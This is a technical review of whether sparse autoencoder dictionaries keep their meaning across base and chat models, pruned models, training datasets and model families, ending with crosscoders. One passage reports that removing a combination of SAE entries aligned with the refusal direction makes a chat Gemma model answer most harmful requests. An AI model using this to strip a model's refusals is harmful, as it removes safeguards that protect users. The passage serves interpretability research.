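SAEs trained on a base model often work on its chat version too, by the usual measures of reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed its activations with two sets of SAEs, one trained on the base model and one on the chat model. The base SAEs harmed the model's predictions only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but left more of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on predictions. However, researchers found in 2024 that dictionaries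 for the first Gemma 2B did not transfer to its chat version, whose weights were unusually different from the base model's.

The most detailed test is in *Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026). They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 entries and k = 100 on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, more than the further 2% to 3% added by switching from the base model to the chat model.

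Good reconstruction does not mean that the entries keep their meanings. Galichin and colleagues ran each base model and its chat version on identical text and picked out the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. For each of these tokens, they calculated

overlap = (entries active in both models) / (entries active in either)

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so of the 100 entries active each time, only about 18 to 67 were the same. Some of the turnover could be weakly active entries swapping places near the TopK cut-off, which takes very little change in the activation. But the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the new entries did capture part of what fine-tuning had changed.

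Galichin and colleagues then looked at how chat models refuse harmful requests. Earlier work had found that a single direction controls refusal and that removing it makes a model comply. In Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 entries whose activity rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five entries were on both lists.

| | 64 entries chosen on the chat model | 64 entries chosen on the base model |
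|---|---|---|
| Cosine of best combination with refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the combination | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding it | About 50% | Under 5% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gave existing features new uses. The interventions support this, since a combination of entries from the base dictionary controlled refusal in the chat model. But a cosine of 0.51 means the 64 entries account for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could include directions that the base dictionary lacks.

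An entry keeps its number and decoder direction in the fine-tuned model, but its label may no longer be accurate. Labels describe when an entry fires, and these entries fire on harmful requests in one model but not the other. Anyone who relies on the published labels has to test them again on the new model.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the corresponding base SAE and trained it further on the chat model's responses. Each entry keeps its number, so a researcher can compare entry 500 before and after the further training. SAEs that share a starting point tend to end up similar, however, so their similarity is little evidence that the two models have the same features.

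*How Pruning Reshapes Features* applied the official SAEs to Gemma models with some of their weights deleted. One method, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights, and another, Wanda, also takes into account the size of each weight's inputs.

| Model | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | Active entries (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 |
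| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 93.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 0.369 | 52.9 |

The dictionaries worked much better with Wanda, but the Gemma 3 figures may overstate how well. Eleven entries explain 99% of the variance in Gemma 3, while 89 entries explain only 73% in Gemma 2. A single dominant direction in Gemma 3, like those Delisle and Tan found in other models, would produce this contrast. Most of the variance would then be easy to reconstruct whatever happened to the other features. Even so, Wanda more than doubled the error.

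### Dictionaries carry their training text with them

Galichin and colleagues' finding that the text matters more than the model fits an earlier result on refusal. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* studied a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, using SAEs trained on the model's activations on web text. These SAEs could not represent the refusal direction in a sparse, interpretable way, and their most relevant entry steered the model less well than the direction itself. An SAE trained on conversations did better. A dictionary can therefore miss an important direction in the model it was trained on if the training text rarely activates it.

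*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effect of the training text with that of the random seed. It uses TopK SAEs with 12,288 entries, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and counts the entries in one dictionary that have a close neighbour in another. One of the four training datasets, TinyStories, consists of simple synthetic stories, and the other three contain mostly web text.

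| What differed | Entries matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 55% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

The SAEs trained on different texts are listed with the same seed, which apparently gave them the advantage of a common start, yet their dictionaries matched less than those trained with different seeds. Unsurprisingly, children's stories produce few of the features found in web pages. The 29% for two broad collections is more worrying, because either would be a reasonable choice for training a reference dictionary. Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in Pythia 70M, but the results are compatible, since a moderate fall in the average cosine can push many features below a fixed threshold. Both results come from small models, and the effect could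 differ in larger ones.

Gemma Scope has a similar bias. Its SAEs reduced the model's predictive accuracy most on multilingual transcripts of the European Parliament and least on formulaic mathematics problems. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the weakness on the transcripts to mostly English training text. The name of a reference dictionary should therefore identify its training text, along with its size and sparsity.

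Even on suitable text, an entry that detects a concept in one setting may miss it in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for Gemma Scope entries that detect whether a question is answerable, then tested them on other kinds of questions. The entries performed inconsistently on new datasets, and within the original domain they did worse than simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. A label such as "unanswerable question" may therefore be unreliable beyond the examples that suggested it.

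### One dictionary for several models

A dictionary does not transfer directly between unrelated models, because their activations can have different numbers of dimensions and no common axes. Researchers can still pair entries that fire on the same tokens and test whether the paired entries are arranged similarly in the two spaces. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this. As a control, it also compares two SAEs trained on the same model, Pythia 70M, with different seeds. Their average similarity at the same layer was only 0.376, where an SAE compared with itself scores 1. A modest score between two different models may therefore reflect differences between the SAEs more than differences between the models. The control SAEs were trained on just 100 million tokens, and better ones might well have agreed more.

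Another approach is to translate the dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted an affine map between the residual streams of a small model and a larger one:

x_large ≈ A·x_small + b

Here A is a matrix and b is a constant offset. A decoder direction d in the small model becomes A·d in the larger one, and its number stays the same. Starting from a translated SAE could reduce the compute needed to train one for the larger model by 50%. This suggests that the two models represent many of the same things in similar arrangements, but the quality of the translation differed noticeably between features for meaning and features for text structure. The larger model may also represent things that the small one lacks, and a translated dictionary has no entries for them without further training.

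A crosscoder avoids both matching and translation by learning one dictionary for two models. Each entry has a single strength on a given token and a separate decoder direction for each model. If the chat model's direction is long and the base model's has a length near zero, the entry appears to represent something that fine-tuning added.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that a concept can look new in the chat model even though both models have it. In the original crosscoder design, the sparsity penalty grows with the length of the concept's direction in each model. If the base model uses the concept only weakly, shrinking its direction to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Everyone can refer to the resulting dictionary entry by the same number, but what the entry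 implies about the two models depends on the loss used in training.

The same design can join layers instead of models. Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders that cover four layers of each Gemma 3 model, so a feature that persists across those layers can have one entry instead of four. McDougall and colleagues initialized the crosscoders from the single-layer SAEs, skipping entries in later layers that duplicated one they had already chosen. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points throughout training. They take this as evidence that the single-layer features were good approximations, although directions can also stay close because moving them would barely reduce the training loss.
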